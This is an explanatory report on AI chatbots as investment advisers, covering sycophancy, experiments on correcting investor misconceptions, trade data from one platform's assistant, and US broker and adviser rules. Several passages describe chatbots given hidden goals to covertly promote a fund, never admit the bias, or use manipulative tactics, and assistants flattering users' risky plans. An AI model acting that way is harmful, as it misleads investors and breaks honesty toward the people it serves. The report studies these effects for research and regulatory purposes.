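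If a bullish chatbot persuades Omar to expect 7%, he becomes overoptimistic by two percentage points and puts 72% into the fund. His loss from holding the wrong share falls to about $100 a year. The chatbot would have to raise his forecast above 10% to leave him worse off than when he started. Dana's forecast is already far above what the evidence supports, so the same push would add to her losses. A bullish default can therefore help some users and harm others while giving all of them the same forecast, and an average effect on users' optimism doesn't show which is more common.

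The potential gains from investing are large over a lifetime. According to Stanford's business school's summary of simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, many of the simulated people who followed a chatbot's advice retired with more than $1 million, while around 40% of the real people who wrote the questions had less than $10,000 in savings. This comparison overstates the benefit of the chatbots' advice, because the real people had not all reached retirement and the simulated ones followed every piece of advice for decades. Still, it shows why an assistant that discouraged all enthusiasm for shares would also do harm.

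The Frankfurt experiment left little room for the kind of harm Dana faces. Participants could choose only two funds or cash, so someone who became far too bullish could not put most of the money into one company. A general-purpose chatbot has no such limit, so it could lead a nervous saver to invest and, a few questions later, help the same person choose a chip stock.

### A chatbot with instructions to correct

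Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of mistaken ideas about investing. In three preregistered studies, American adults who worked full-time rated their agreement with ten statements on a scale from −100 to 100, without knowing that all ten were misconceptions. Each participant then explained why they believed the statement they had rated highest. In the chatbot groups, this explanation began a conversation with GPT-4o, after which the participant rated the statement again.

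Six of the ten statements were optimistic about returns, risks or costs:

- Better-run companies are always better stocks to buy.
- Stocks that Wall Street analysts rate as a "buy" will outperform.
- Actively managed funds tend to earn higher returns.
- Real estate is always a safe investment.
- Trading without commissions costs nothing.
- Concentrating money in a few stocks is a good idea for most people.

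A seventh statement, about picking the market's peaks and troughs, was closer to overconfidence. The others concerned dividend-paying stocks, how to choose between similar funds, and whether all funds that track the S&P 500 are interchangeable. None involved the mistake of avoiding shares altogether, so the studies can't show whether a chatbot that corrects mistaken beliefs would help Omar.

In the second and largest study, about 62% of participants chose one of the six optimistic statements as their strongest belief. The most common of these, chosen by 159 of 721 people, was that better-run companies are always better stocks. Dana may well believe this too, but an excellent company can be a poor investment if its price already reflects its excellence. Only 28 people chose the statement about concentration, the more dangerous part of Dana's plan.

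The researchers instructed the corrective chatbot to persuade the participant of the opposite of the statement. They gave it arguments based on the reasoning of finance professors and told it to draw on the participant's own explanation. They also told it to reply in four or five sentences, using simple language.

In the first study, participants argued with the chatbot about a misconception and about a neutral statement, such as whether cats are better pets than dogs. Their belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than their belief in the neutral statement, or about 18 points more after adjusting for how strongly they believed each one at the start. On average, they ended up close to zero, neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the misconception, so the conversation usually created doubt without convincing them that it was false.

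The correction lasted at least ten days among the people who returned, but only 114 of 278 did. They resembled the others in age, income, education and financial literacy, though people who resented the chatbot's arguments may still have been less likely to return. The first study also had no group that went without a chatbot. When a statement is chosen because people rated it highest, they tend to rate it lower the second time. In the second study, that drop was about 10 points even among people who had only defined some financial terms. The chatbot therefore probably did not cause all of the lasting change in the first study.

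### Discussion without correction

The second study compared the corrective chatbot with three alternatives. One group discussed the misconception with a neutral chatbot, another only wrote down why they believed it, and the third defined financial terms as an unrelated task. Ross and colleagues counted participants as entrenched if their belief in the misconception rose by at least five points.

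| What participants did | Average belief, compared with the unrelated task | Share entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | – | 10.8% |
| Wrote down their reasons | +1 | 19.6% |
| Discussed it with a neutral chatbot | +2 | 27.6% |
| Discussed it with a corrective chatbot | −49 | 8.3% |

The corrective chatbot's effect of 49 points on a 200-point scale is very large for a short conversation. The effect was larger for people with stronger initial beliefs, and the estimates imply about 38 points for someone who started at 40 and about 62 for someone who started at 80. This is roughly what would happen if most people ended up near zero wherever they started.

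The researchers removed 41 people from the corrective group because they had sent fewer than three relevant messages, and applied no such filter to the other groups. This favours the corrective chatbot, since the people who remained had engaged with it. But the filter can't account for the result, because the average effect would still have been about 38 points even if those 41 had changed their minds no more than people in the unrelated task.

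The finding about entrenchment needs caution because the neutral chatbot did not reliably raise average belief in the misconceptions. If more people than usual moved at least five points towards a misconception and the average did not change, others must have moved further away from it. Discussing a belief may shift people's ratings in both directions, while people who spend the time defining "dividend" have little reason to change theirs. Counting the people who moved at least five points the other way would help to show whether the neutral chatbot moved people towards the misconceptions more than away from them.

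Writing down reasons without a chatbot raised the rate of entrenchment by about nine percentage points, roughly half the increase of about 17 points from discussing them with the neutral chatbot. The difference between these two groups is only modestly significant (p = 0.038). Typing out a long argument for her stock may therefore make Dana more certain before the assistant replies.

Ross and colleagues suggest that the neutral chatbot made the misconceptions seem legitimate. A conversation partner who takes a belief seriously and doesn't challenge it may make it seem reasonable. If so, entrenchment should be greatest among people who saw their belief as more legitimate after the conversation, but they didn't test this.

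A second part of the explanation is that GPT-4o didn't consistently recognise the misconceptions as false. The researchers paired each one with a correct statement and asked the model five times how strongly it agreed with each, on the same scale from −100 to 100. A consistent model would have agreed with the correct statement about as strongly as it disagreed with the mistaken one. GPT-4o gave several misconceptions positive scores on average, and its answers on some ranged from agreement to disagreement. Two participants with the same belief could therefore have received very different replies.

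This shows that the model could have validated a misconception, but not that it did so in the conversations. It would help to know whether entrenchment was more common for the statements GPT-4o tended to agree with. Five answers per statement is also a small sample, and the result applies only to one model from 2024. A newer model that reliably recognised all ten errors might have included a correction even in a conversation meant to be neutral.

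The instructions probably mattered at least as much as the model's own views. The neutral chatbot was instructed to understand why the user held the belief, refer to the user's reasoning and avoid changing the user's mind in any direction. Only the corrective chatbot had the professors' arguments. The paper also says only the corrective group had a conversation of several turns, although the neutral chatbot's instructions mention follow-up questions. The gap of about 50 points between the two chatbots may therefore combine the effects of intent, better arguments and a longer exchange.

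Zaino, in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, reports that So presented the findings as evidence about "off-the-shelf" chatbots. According to So, these have essentially the same effect on misconceptions as a text box, partly because they are often sycophantic. But the neutral chatbot wasn't really off the shelf, since an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to avoid changing a user's mind. The ordinary chatbot at Carnegie Mellon raised many arguments against people's leanings and moderated their choices. A fairer reading of the MIT result is that an instruction to stay neutral can stop a model from raising objections it might otherwise have raised. A broker that told its assistant to discuss investments without giving opinions on them could get a similar result.

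The broad answers that Leung and Urminsky tested included arguments for and against, whereas the MIT chatbot took no side and worked mainly with the arguments the user had brought. Dana would have a thoughtful conversation with it about demand for chips, but neither she nor the chatbot would mention that the stock might already be expensive.

### Answers pitched below the user's level

The third study varied the complexity of the corrective chatbot's language. Participants placed themselves in one of seven bands of financial knowledge. The chatbot then used language that matched their band or was at least three bands too high or too low. At the lowest level, it had to avoid words such as "stocks" and "portfolio" and speak simply enough for a child of about 12 to understand. At the highest level, it used the vocabulary of graduate finance courses.

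Belief in the misconceptions fell by about 54 points with matched language and 67 with language that was too advanced, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell by only 26 points when the language was too simple. People who received the simple version also found it less convincing and less useful, and thought the AI less competent.

The effect of simple language in the third study is uncertain. With seven bands and a gap of at least three, only people who rated themselves average or better could receive an answer that was too simple, and only people who rated themselves average or worse could receive one that was too advanced. In the first study, people with above-average knowledge changed their beliefs by about 23 points less than people with below-average knowledge. Some of the difference in the third study may therefore come from who was in each group rather than from the chatbot's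 language.

The filter for relevant messages also kept far fewer people in the matched-language group (44% of recruits) than in the simple-language group (80%). If none of the people removed had changed their minds, the average fall would have been about 25 points with matched language and 22 with simple language. That extreme case is unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the filter.

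It is still plausible that investors dismiss advice that seems too basic for them. Dana can probably discuss production capacity and profit margins at length. If the assistant simply tells her to diversify, she may conclude that it doesn't understand the industry. A warning that used her own figures would be harder to dismiss.

### Limits of correction as a safeguard

An assistant can correct a belief only if the user reveals it, which may give AI an advantage over a human adviser. Zaino describes another study, by So with Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago, in which people were less willing to tell an adviser about a money problem caused by frivolous spending than about one caused by a medical emergency. Zaino reports that people are more open with an AI in such cases because they don't expect it to judge them.

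Someone also has to decide which beliefs are mistaken. At MIT, finance professors supplied the reasoning, and the ten statements mostly contradict well-established findings, though some are more clearly wrong than others. Index funds are not all interchangeable, because their fees differ, but whether dividend-paying stocks suit someone depends partly on their taxes and need for income. A company with millions of users would need a much longer list, and many of the added beliefs would be more debatable.

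Leaving the decision to the model doesn't solve this problem. GPT-4o tended to agree with several of the misconceptions, and Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found misconceptions in models' stock recommendations. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* reports that leading models follow the advice commonly given to private investors when it differs from what academic finance prescribes. A model that relied on its own judgement might therefore "correct" a user who had learned the academic view.

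Unlike the ten statements, Dana's belief is a forecast. The MIT instructions require the chatbot to argue for the opposite of what the user believes, which here is that the stock won't double within a year. That is very likely to be true, but under the textbook model the stock still has a 7% to 11% chance of doubling. A chatbot that persuaded Dana that doubling was impossible would have replaced one unjustified certainty with another. The size of the shift is also a poor measure of success for a forecast. If −100 means impossible and 100 means certain, a fall of 49 points is about 25 percentage points of probability. Someone who started at 95% would end at about 70%, which is still far too high.

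Corrective instructions could still address the general ideas behind Dana's forecast. If she believes that a well-run company must be a good stock, the assistant can explain why that doesn't follow. It can also explain the problem with putting 60% of her savings into one company. Neither explanation requires a prediction about the chip maker. For the forecast itself, a broad answer that gives the case on both sides and the historical odds seems better than persuasion, because nobody has to decide in advance what the stock will do. But if she makes a textbook error, giving both sides could make a false claim look like an open question.

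The instructions would work just as well for someone with other aims, since the chatbot could apparently also change people's minds about neutral statements, such as those about cats and dogs, where there was nothing to correct. In the first MIT study, the appendix's estimates imply that people's ratings of the neutral statements fell by about half after the chatbot argued against them. In the second study, people who did the unrelated task lowered their ratings by only about a fifth, so rating a statement again is unlikely to explain most of that fall.

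Participants with less financial knowledge found the chatbot more credible and changed their beliefs more. This helps when the correction is right, but the same people are probably the least able to notice when it is wrong. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found that a chatbot could steer people towards whichever of two funds it promoted, even the worse one. The MIT instructions leave a blank for the belief to be attacked, so a company that earns money when customers trade could insert "It is usually best to leave my portfolio alone."

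## What investors do with the advice: recorded trades and a choice between two funds

Unlike the participants in the Frankfurt and MIT experiments, customers of Mezzi, an American wealth platform, were investing their own savings. The company has records of what they asked its AI assistant, what it answered and what they then bought. Baldinger (2026) used these records in *Generative AI and Retail Investment* and found that customers shifted their purchases towards index funds after they started using the assistant. An assistant that mainly encouraged people to back their favourite stocks would have had the opposite effect, although the average result may not show what happened to customers who had a favourite.

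### Purchases before and after adoption

Mezzi introduced the assistant, which is based on ChatGPT and Gemini, in November 2024. Gupta (2026) reports in *Your Portfolio on AI* that the data include about 70,000 pairs of questions and answers and several years of trades in every account a customer has linked, including accounts at other brokers. Gupta supervises Baldinger's doctorate, so the post is not an independent assessment.

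Baldinger considered three possible effects of the assistant. It might improve diversification by giving sound advice. It might lead investors to buy more stocks, either by making companies easier to research or by making investors more confident in their ability to pick stocks. Or it might change nothing, because sycophantic replies only affirmed what people already intended to do. Reinforcement could produce either of the last two results, since a more confident investor may buy more of a stock or just go ahead with a planned purchase.

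Customers started using the assistant in different months, so Baldinger used a staggered difference-in-differences design. This compares the change in customers' purchases after they adopt the assistant with the change over the same months among customers who haven't adopted it. Suppose index funds rise from 33% to 42% of purchases among customers who start in March, and from 33% to 34.4% among those who haven't started. The second change reflects whatever else was happening at the time, so the estimated effect is 9 − 1.4, or 7.6 percentage points.

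Gupta describes the effect Baldinger found as 23% of the average before adoption, which implies that index funds went from about 33% of new purchases to about 41%, or about $760 more per $10,000 of purchases. The increase appeared in the month of adoption and was still there nine months later. The investments people bought also had lower fees and 11% to 14% less of the volatility that diversification can remove.

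The two groups' purchases had followed similar paths before adoption, which makes the comparison more credible. But customers chose when to start using the assistant. Someone who had just decided to tidy up a messy portfolio might open the assistant and buy an index fund in the same month, and researchers could not detect that decision from the person's earlier trades.

Baldinger also estimated return loss, the expected return an investor gives up by holding a poorly diversified portfolio instead of a diversified one with equal risk. If Dana's stock has a volatility of 30%, her plan to put 60% of her savings into it gives the whole account a volatility of 18%. If the stock's expected return is 4 percentage points above the savings rate, the account's is 2.4 points above it. A broad index fund with the same 18% volatility might have an expected return 5 points above the savings rate, so her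 return loss is 2.6 percentage points, or $1,300 a year.

Adopting the assistant reduced return loss by 43 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on average, and by 101 basis points for less diversified portfolios. On $50,000, those reductions equal $215 and $505 a year. Even the larger improvement would leave Dana with most of her loss. These figures are estimates of expected return, not money customers have earned.

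Return loss also doesn't measure the other fault in her plan, taking so much risk with no reserve. If she moved the whole $50,000 into the index fund, her return loss would fall to zero.

### New instructions in December

In December 2025 Mezzi rewrote the assistant's system prompt to encourage recommendations of specific tickers, the codes that identify listed shares and funds. It reversed the change in January. According to Gupta, the share of answers that recommended buying a particular ticker rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. The share of purchases that went into funds rose by 8 percentage points with the new prompt and fell by 8 when Mezzi withdrew it.

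This is a natural experiment because the company, not its customers, chose when the prompt changed. Individual decisions to reorganize a portfolio can't explain why so many customers acted just then. But many Americans rearrange their investments in December for tax reasons, so a rise in December that disappears in January could be seasonal. A comparison with the previous December, or with customers who weren't using the assistant, would help to rule that out, but Gupta doesn't mention either in the post.

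Purchases also didn't change in proportion to recommendations. Ticker recommendations rose by 15 points and later fell by 27, but the fund share moved by 8 points each time. Customers may have remembered the earlier advice, or the assistant may have kept suggesting index funds without naming one.

According to Gupta, the new prompt encouraged the assistant to name tickers but didn't specifically encourage funds. Fund purchases rose because the assistant tended to recommend funds. In *AI managed household portfolios*, models asked to beat the market favoured chip companies, so the same prompt might well have led investors to buy more chip stocks if they had asked an assistant how to beat the market.

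When the assistant recommended a purchase, customers made it within ten trading days 36% of the time. In an interview reported in *Mezzi CEO Says AI Wealth Advice Is Driving Real Investment Decisions* (Prior, 2026), Mezzi's chief executive, Manish Jain, presents this as proof that people follow AI advice. But some of those customers would have bought the same thing anyway. For example, an investor who puts money into the same index fund every month will often match the advice by coincidence. If 20% would have made the purchase in that time without the advice, the advice accounts for 16 of the 36 percentage points.

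Customers acted more often on answers that discussed their own holdings, while other personal details made no detectable difference. Gupta concludes that discussing people's holdings persuades them where generic advice to diversify has failed. The association could also arise because people who are about to buy ask more specific questions and get more specific answers. If Gupta is right, an assistant that has access to data showing that one company makes up 60% of Dana's savings is more likely to change her mind than one that gives only general advice. Anthropic's personal finance feature, which doesn't have access to holdings, would lack that advantage unless she told it what she owned.

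### Customers with a favourite stock

Customers asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their questions, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers, so it was not just repeating their ideas. When a question didn't mention a particular stock or ticker, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds.

Dana's question would mention a company, and the 90% figure leaves out conversations in which the customer already has one in mind. The average effect on purchases doesn't show how those customers responded either. If eight customers in ten raised their index-fund share by 12 points and the other two, both enthusiasts, cut theirs by 10, the average would still be an increase of 7.6 points. Baldinger does report large differences between investors. The data include the wording of every question, so researchers should be able to identify customers who sounded sure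 of a stock and see what they did next.

The larger gain among less diversified customers is encouraging but doesn't answer this question, because people can hold a concentrated portfolio without having strong views about it. Jain describes customers who had kept Apple or Google shares for 15 years alongside an index fund. Some of them may never have got round to selling, or wanted to avoid the tax, and might have needed only a nudge.

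Mezzi's customers are also unlike Dana. According to Prior, they are typically between 40 and 70 years old and worth more than $1 million, and some already have a human adviser. The company presents itself as a fiduciary that steers people away from single stocks, so it may attract customers willing to hear that advice. Mezzi also supplied the data, although Baldinger worked for the company unpaid and reports no financial interest in it.

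Trades also do not reveal beliefs. A customer could become more confident that a chip stock will double, yet put this month's money into an index fund and buy the stock next year. Baldinger's results are therefore good evidence that an assistant can improve what people buy, but much weaker evidence that it does not affect their optimism.

Other studies of trading have less direct evidence. WashU Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study that used ChatGPT to score the mood of companies' earnings calls over 19 years, then compared the scores with trades by private investors and professional short-sellers. Private investors' trades resembled the professionals' more closely after ChatGPT's release, but trading data alone don't show who was using it.

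In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025) studied conversations about the stock market on one of China's largest AI platforms. They found that differences between users explained most of the variation in the answers' characteristics. This could be because the model adapts to each user's views or because users ask different kinds of question. Answers with more accurate trading signals received better feedback and kept people coming back, so users do not reward agreement alone. However, a person saving for retirement won't find out within days whether the advice was right, as someone trading on a signal may.

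On the same platform, AI use was associated with more informed trading, whereas on WallStreetBets, Hirshleifer and colleagues found signs of noise trading after AI-written posts. CUHK Business School, where one of the researchers works, reports that positive answers about a stock coincided with higher same-day returns. This doesn't show that the answers moved prices, because a model with access to the morning's good news will give positive answers about a stock that is already rising.

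### One fund in more than half of the recommendations

VTI, a Vanguard fund that holds almost the entire American stock market, made up 54% of the Mezzi assistant's recommendations but has 16% of the assets in its category. Gupta suspects the imbalance comes from Reddit, which has a large community of "Bogleheads", followers of Vanguard's founder John Bogle, who argued for cheap index funds.

This is a mild problem for an individual customer, because VTI holds only American companies but spreads money over thousands of them. Gupta worries about what happens if most investors receive the same advice. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) had already warned that reliance on a few AI providers could lead to herding and make market shocks worse. Herding into a fund that buys every company in proportion to its size is less likely to distort individual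 prices than herding into five chip stocks, but it would still give whoever controls the default recommendation a lot of influence over where people's savings go.

### Two providers of the same index fund

Mezzi's new prompt happened to move people towards cheap funds. Greubel and colleagues tested what would happen if a company used the same power to sell a worse one. In April and May 2026 they had participants set up a savings plan with six payments. Participants first chose how much of each 100-unit payment to put into an index fund. They then chose between two providers of that fund:

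| | Fee on each payment | Fee on the final value |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 2 units | 9% |
| Provider B | 6 units | 3% |

Both funds track the same index, so the market can't affect which is better. The final value is:

(payment − fee on the payment) × (1 − fee on the final value) × growth of the index

Someone who invests 50 units each time has, before growth, 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 units with provider A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 with provider B, so A is better even if the index crashes. Someone who invests 100 units has 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B, so B is better. The two providers are equal at about 67 units.

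A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then promoted one of the providers, chosen at random. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes its instructions, which were to steer people subtly and never admit to favouring a provider. In other groups, the adviser was a person who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider. The share of investors who chose the better provider was:

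| Source of advice | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Lay adviser | 80% | 49% |
| Professional adviser | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% of participants chose correctly. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 24 percentage points or lowered it by 29, depending on what the researchers had told it to promote. The same model picked the better provider in 99% of 1,000 tests when asked to, so its bad advice came from the instruction, not poor arithmetic.

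The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than lay advisers. Its advantage over professionals is uncertain, because only 200 investors spoke to a professional and the advisers reported their own profession. Participants most often sent just one message, so persuading them didn't require a long conversation.

Even people who would have chosen well on their own could be misled. Among those investing at least 67 units, 88% picked the better provider without advice, but only 48% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the other one. This group scored higher on financial literacy, but many of them may have been right only because they chose the lower percentage fee, a rule that gives the correct answer above 67 units and the wrong one below it. A plausible argument about the other fee could easily change the minds of people who chose this way.

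The stakes were also very low. Choosing the wrong provider cost someone investing 100 units about 6 pence, averaged over the index's possible outcomes. Accepting the chatbot's answer was a reasonable way to save effort, and people would probably check more carefully if they were investing their life savings. But small percentage fees are easy to overlook outside the laboratory too.

The providers' names, TurquoiseLake and Bellerophon, were invented, so no participant was attached to either, and the experiment tests steering rather than reinforcement. In Dana's case, an assistant could do both. If her broker earns money when she trades, an assistant that promotes the broker's interest will tell her to go ahead, which is also what she wants to hear.

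### Disclosing the bank's interest

Investors using the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. Knowing this made almost no difference to what they chose, as the table shows. The estimate is imprecise, and the disclosure could have raised correct choices by about nine points when the chatbot promoted the worse provider, but even that would have offset less than a third of the fall in correct choices that the promotion caused.

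The disclosure left out how large the bonus was and which provider would earn it, so investors couldn't tell whether the chatbot was recommending the bank's favourite or advising against it. Some may also have been happy for another participant to get the money. Even naming the product may not be enough. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which chatbots sold more sponsored products and an explicit sponsorship notice did not significantly weaken the effect.

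People can't tell which fund is cheaper just from knowing that an adviser has a motive. The banner about agreeable chatbots that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. A more useful notice for someone investing 100 units might say that provider A will leave them about 2% worse off whatever the market does. Greubel and colleagues didn't test such a message.

They propose taking the burden off the customer instead. If two products offer the same benefits and one pays less in every outcome, the company shouldn't recommend the worse one unless it records a reason specific to that client. An automatic check could enforce this for index funds. This rule wouldn't help Dana, because no alternative beats her stock in every outcome; if the stock doubles, for example, it will beat the index fund.

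Customer ratings would be a poor substitute for such a check. On a five-point scale, people rated the neutral chatbot's advice 4.08 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The researchers suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt an audit, but most people who got bad advice seem to have been fairly content with it.

### Arguments for a fund people already favour

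In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked people in Britain, the United States and India to divide a hypothetical sum between two funds, with the aim of making the most profit over five years. The task had no right answer. In the British and American version, one fund invested in 500 large companies and might gain 8% in a good year or lose 2% in a bad one. The other invested in newer technology companies and might gain or lose 25% or more.

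Participants then discussed the funds with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal of promoting one fund. Some versions were told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, while others were told not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A comparison group instead read six cards with similarly one-sided arguments.

One result comes close to showing reinforcement. When a participant was neutral or already favoured the fund the model was arguing for, the researchers recorded whether the participant moved further towards that fund. This happened significantly more often after a conversation than after the cards, and most often when the model had instructions to manipulate. Although Gemini did not choose its side to please anyone, participants who happened to agree with it heard a series of arguments for something they already believed, much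 as Dana would from a sycophantic assistant.

The result combines both funds, so it includes cautious people who became more cautious. It also counts how many people moved but doesn't measure how far they moved. Because the cards were one-sided too, the comparison shows what a conversation adds to reading one-sided cards, but not how either would compare with balanced information.

People who had talked to the model were also more likely to stake a bonus of about a dollar on their chosen strategy. This is a sign of influence on behaviour, as the researchers say, but not of recklessness. Keeping the dollar was arguably the mistake, given the terms. The stake doubled if the strategy gained more than 5%, halved if it lost more than 5%, and otherwise stayed the same. For someone entirely in the steadier fund, a typical good year would double the money and a typical bad year would leave it unchanged.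 Even with the riskier fund, an equal chance of doubling or halving a dollar is worth $1.25 on average.

Instructing the assistant to be manipulative made no significant difference to how many people staked the bonus or switched to the fund they had initially opposed. Ordinary one-sided argument was enough to persuade people. A safeguard that only screened replies for fear and false urgency would therefore miss much of the assistant's influence on investors.

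### Evidence of losses

None of these studies identifies a real investor who lost money because an assistant agreed with them. A formal complaint or court filing could include the conversation and the account statements, but what the investor would have bought otherwise would still be open to dispute.

Even a well-documented case would show only that agreement can lead to a loss. A hundred complaints would be little help in estimating how often this happens, because people who ignored a flattering reply, or followed one and made money, have no reason to complain. A platform with linked accounts could learn more by randomly varying whether its assistant objects when a customer proposes a large bet on one stock, then comparing what the two groups buy and how their portfolios perform.

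Surveys of losses are much weaker evidence. The Pearl.com poll counted anyone who reported losing more than $100 by following a chatbot's advice. Someone with $5,000 in an index fund loses that much whenever the fund falls by more than 2%, so even a person who followed excellent advice could truthfully report such a loss after an ordinary bad week. The poll also did not offset losses with gains, and people may be quicker to blame a chatbot for their losses than to credit it for their profits.

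One of the largest simulated estimates of harm is for advice that is too cautious. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* reports that investors who rely on general-purpose AI could miss out on as much as £42,000 in gains per £100,000 over 20 years. The researchers asked nine models and 190 professional advisers to advise the same ten fictional wealthy clients, and most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the professionals did. The professionals' fees would have used up much of the difference in gains.

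## United States: best-interest and fiduciary duties applied to a chatbot conversation

An American broker who recommends a stock must have a reasonable basis for believing that buying it is in the customer's best interest. It is unclear whether any such duty applies when a general-purpose chatbot gives the same advice. The answer depends largely on who runs the assistant and, if a broker runs it, on whether the reply counts as a recommendation. The main rules don't mention sycophancy, so they apply to it only indirectly.

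### When a broker's assistant makes a recommendation

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, adopted a rule called Regulation Best Interest in 2019. The current text is in eCFR's *Regulation best interest*. A broker that recommends a securities transaction or strategy to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest at that moment, without putting its own interest first. To do so, it must meet four obligations:

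- Disclosure: tell the customer in writing about material fees, conflicts of interest and limits on what it may recommend.
- Care: use reasonable diligence to understand the risks, rewards and costs, and have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in this customer's best interest.
- Conflict of interest: keep written policies for disclosing or eliminating conflicts, and for mitigating those that tempt individual employees.
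- Compliance: keep and enforce written policies for following the rest of the rule.

A chip stock could easily be right for some customers, but the care obligation also requires a broker to consider Dana's own profile before its assistant endorses her plan, including her other investments, her risk tolerance and her need for ready cash. She would be putting 60% of her savings into one company, with no other reserve. In the textbook model, with a volatility of 50%, the stock has about a 10% chance of ending the year at half its price or less, compared with a 7% chance of doubling. A broker would probably find it hard to justify recommending that purchase, even if Dana said she could live with the loss. A much smaller purchase might be defensible if she set aside a reserve first.

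The SEC explained in its 2019 release adopting *Regulation Best Interest* that it judges a recommendation by the circumstances when it was made, not in hindsight. A careless recommendation to buy a stock would still be a breach if the stock later doubled in price.

All of this depends on whether there is a recommendation. The SEC declined to define the term precisely, and instead asks whether a communication could reasonably be viewed as a "call to action" and would reasonably influence someone to trade a particular security. A message is more likely to qualify the more it is tailored to one customer. General education, such as explaining diversification, does not count.

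*Suitability Rule And Online Communications* (2001), issued by the predecessor of FINRA (the brokers' self-regulatory body) when online broking was new, has examples that transfer quite well to chatbots. A list of specific securities to buy, generated from the customer's age, finances and risk tolerance, counts as a recommendation, but a ranking of stocks by the customer's own criteria does not. The test is objective, so the firm's intentions don't determine the result, and a disclaimer cannot remove the duty. Under the notice, firms should also review unrequested messages in the same way whether an employee or a computer program initiated them.

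Dana thought of the stock herself, and a broker may carry out her order without checking that it suits her. But if she asks the broker's AI assistant whether to go ahead and it says yes, that reply is probably a recommendation, because it concerns one security, responds to her own plan and could easily persuade her to buy. If the assistant only tells her that demand for chips is strong and that she has thought carefully about the purchase, it is much less clear whether it has made a recommendation, although the praise may make her just as confident.

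A broker can therefore reduce its legal exposure by telling its assistant to discuss customers' ideas without recommending anything. This may not be good for customers, since the neutral chatbot in the MIT experiment left more people entrenched in their misconceptions than an unrelated task did.

FINRA's other rules fill some of this gap. Rule 2210 requires brokers' communications with the public to be fair and balanced, and forbids leaving out a material fact if that would mislead. The rule applies whether or not the broker recommends anything, so a broker could break it by giving a customer five true but one-sided facts about a chip maker. Rule 3110 requires firms to supervise their business, including their correspondence with customers. In June 2024 FINRA reminded its members that these rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

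Supervisors would still find sycophancy hard to spot by reading transcripts, because an encouraging reply to Dana doesn't show what the assistant would have told a sceptic.

The conflict obligation requires brokers to mitigate conflicts that give a "natural person" who works for them an incentive to put the firm's interest or their own ahead of the customer's. A chatbot is not a natural person and earns no commission. If a firm replaces its salespeople with software designed to encourage trading, that clause seems not to apply, and the firm's own conflict falls under a clause that requires it at least to disclose the conflict. Disclosure made almost no difference to investors' choices in the experiment with two fund providers. The broker would still have to meet the care obligation and could not put its own interest ahead of the customer's, but only when the software made a recommendation.

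### Robo-advisers and the fiduciary duty

Robo-advisers usually register under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which makes them fiduciaries. They owe clients a duty of loyalty and a duty of care, which includes giving suitable advice. The *Staff Bulletin on Duty of Care*, by SEC staff, explains that the duty of care covers the whole advisory relationship, whereas a broker's best-interest obligation applies only when it makes a recommendation. If an assistant praised Dana's plan without quite telling her to buy, an adviser would therefore find it harder than a broker to argue that its duty didn't apply.

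An adviser and client can agree to limit the service, but the client cannot waive the adviser's fiduciary duty altogether. A robo-adviser that manages a portfolio of index funds for Dana might reasonably treat a chip stock in another account as outside its service. It would have trouble relying on that limit if its chatbot had just spent ten minutes discussing the stock with her.

SEC staff published guidance on robo-advisers in February 2017, which Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017) reproduces. They had noticed that some firms based their advice entirely on short online questionnaires, with no room for clients to explain an answer and nobody to ask a follow-up question. The staff suggested that firms consider:

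- whether the questions gather enough information to support suitable advice;
- whether the questions are clear, with examples or pop-up explanations where needed;
- whether the system alerts clients to answers that contradict each other, or flags those answers for someone at the firm to review.

The staff also suggested in the guidance that when a client rejects the recommended portfolio and chooses another, the firm explain why a different portfolio might suit the client's goals better, perhaps with a pop-up warning. If Dana said she might need her savings at short notice and then chose the riskiest portfolio, the system should at least point out the conflict. These are suggestions, and a firm can meet its duty in other ways.

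A conversational assistant could do this better than a form because it can ask what the client meant. In the tests by Bakshi and colleagues, asking worked well for mistaken answers.

Adding a chatbot to a robo-adviser can mislead clients about what information the firm uses. The staff warned firms not to imply that they consider information outside the questionnaire if they don't. Suppose Dana tells the chatbot that she has no other reserve, and it replies sympathetically, but the software that builds her portfolio uses only her questionnaire answers. She would reasonably assume that the firm had taken her situation into account.

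### Is the maker of a general-purpose chatbot an investment adviser?

Regulation Best Interest applies only to brokers and their staff, so the company behind a general-purpose chatbot would owe Dana a duty under these federal rules mainly if it were an investment adviser. The Advisers Act defines an adviser as a person or company in the business of advising others about securities for compensation.

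A company that sells chatbot subscriptions could plausibly meet each part of this definition. SEC staff have long read "compensation" to include almost any economic benefit, so a monthly fee might be enough even if the service does many other things. Advising doesn't have to be the company's main business. Staff consider, among other things, whether the company presents itself as an adviser and whether it gives specific advice more than rarely. OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT's finance feature doesn't replace professional advice is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't present itself as an adviser.

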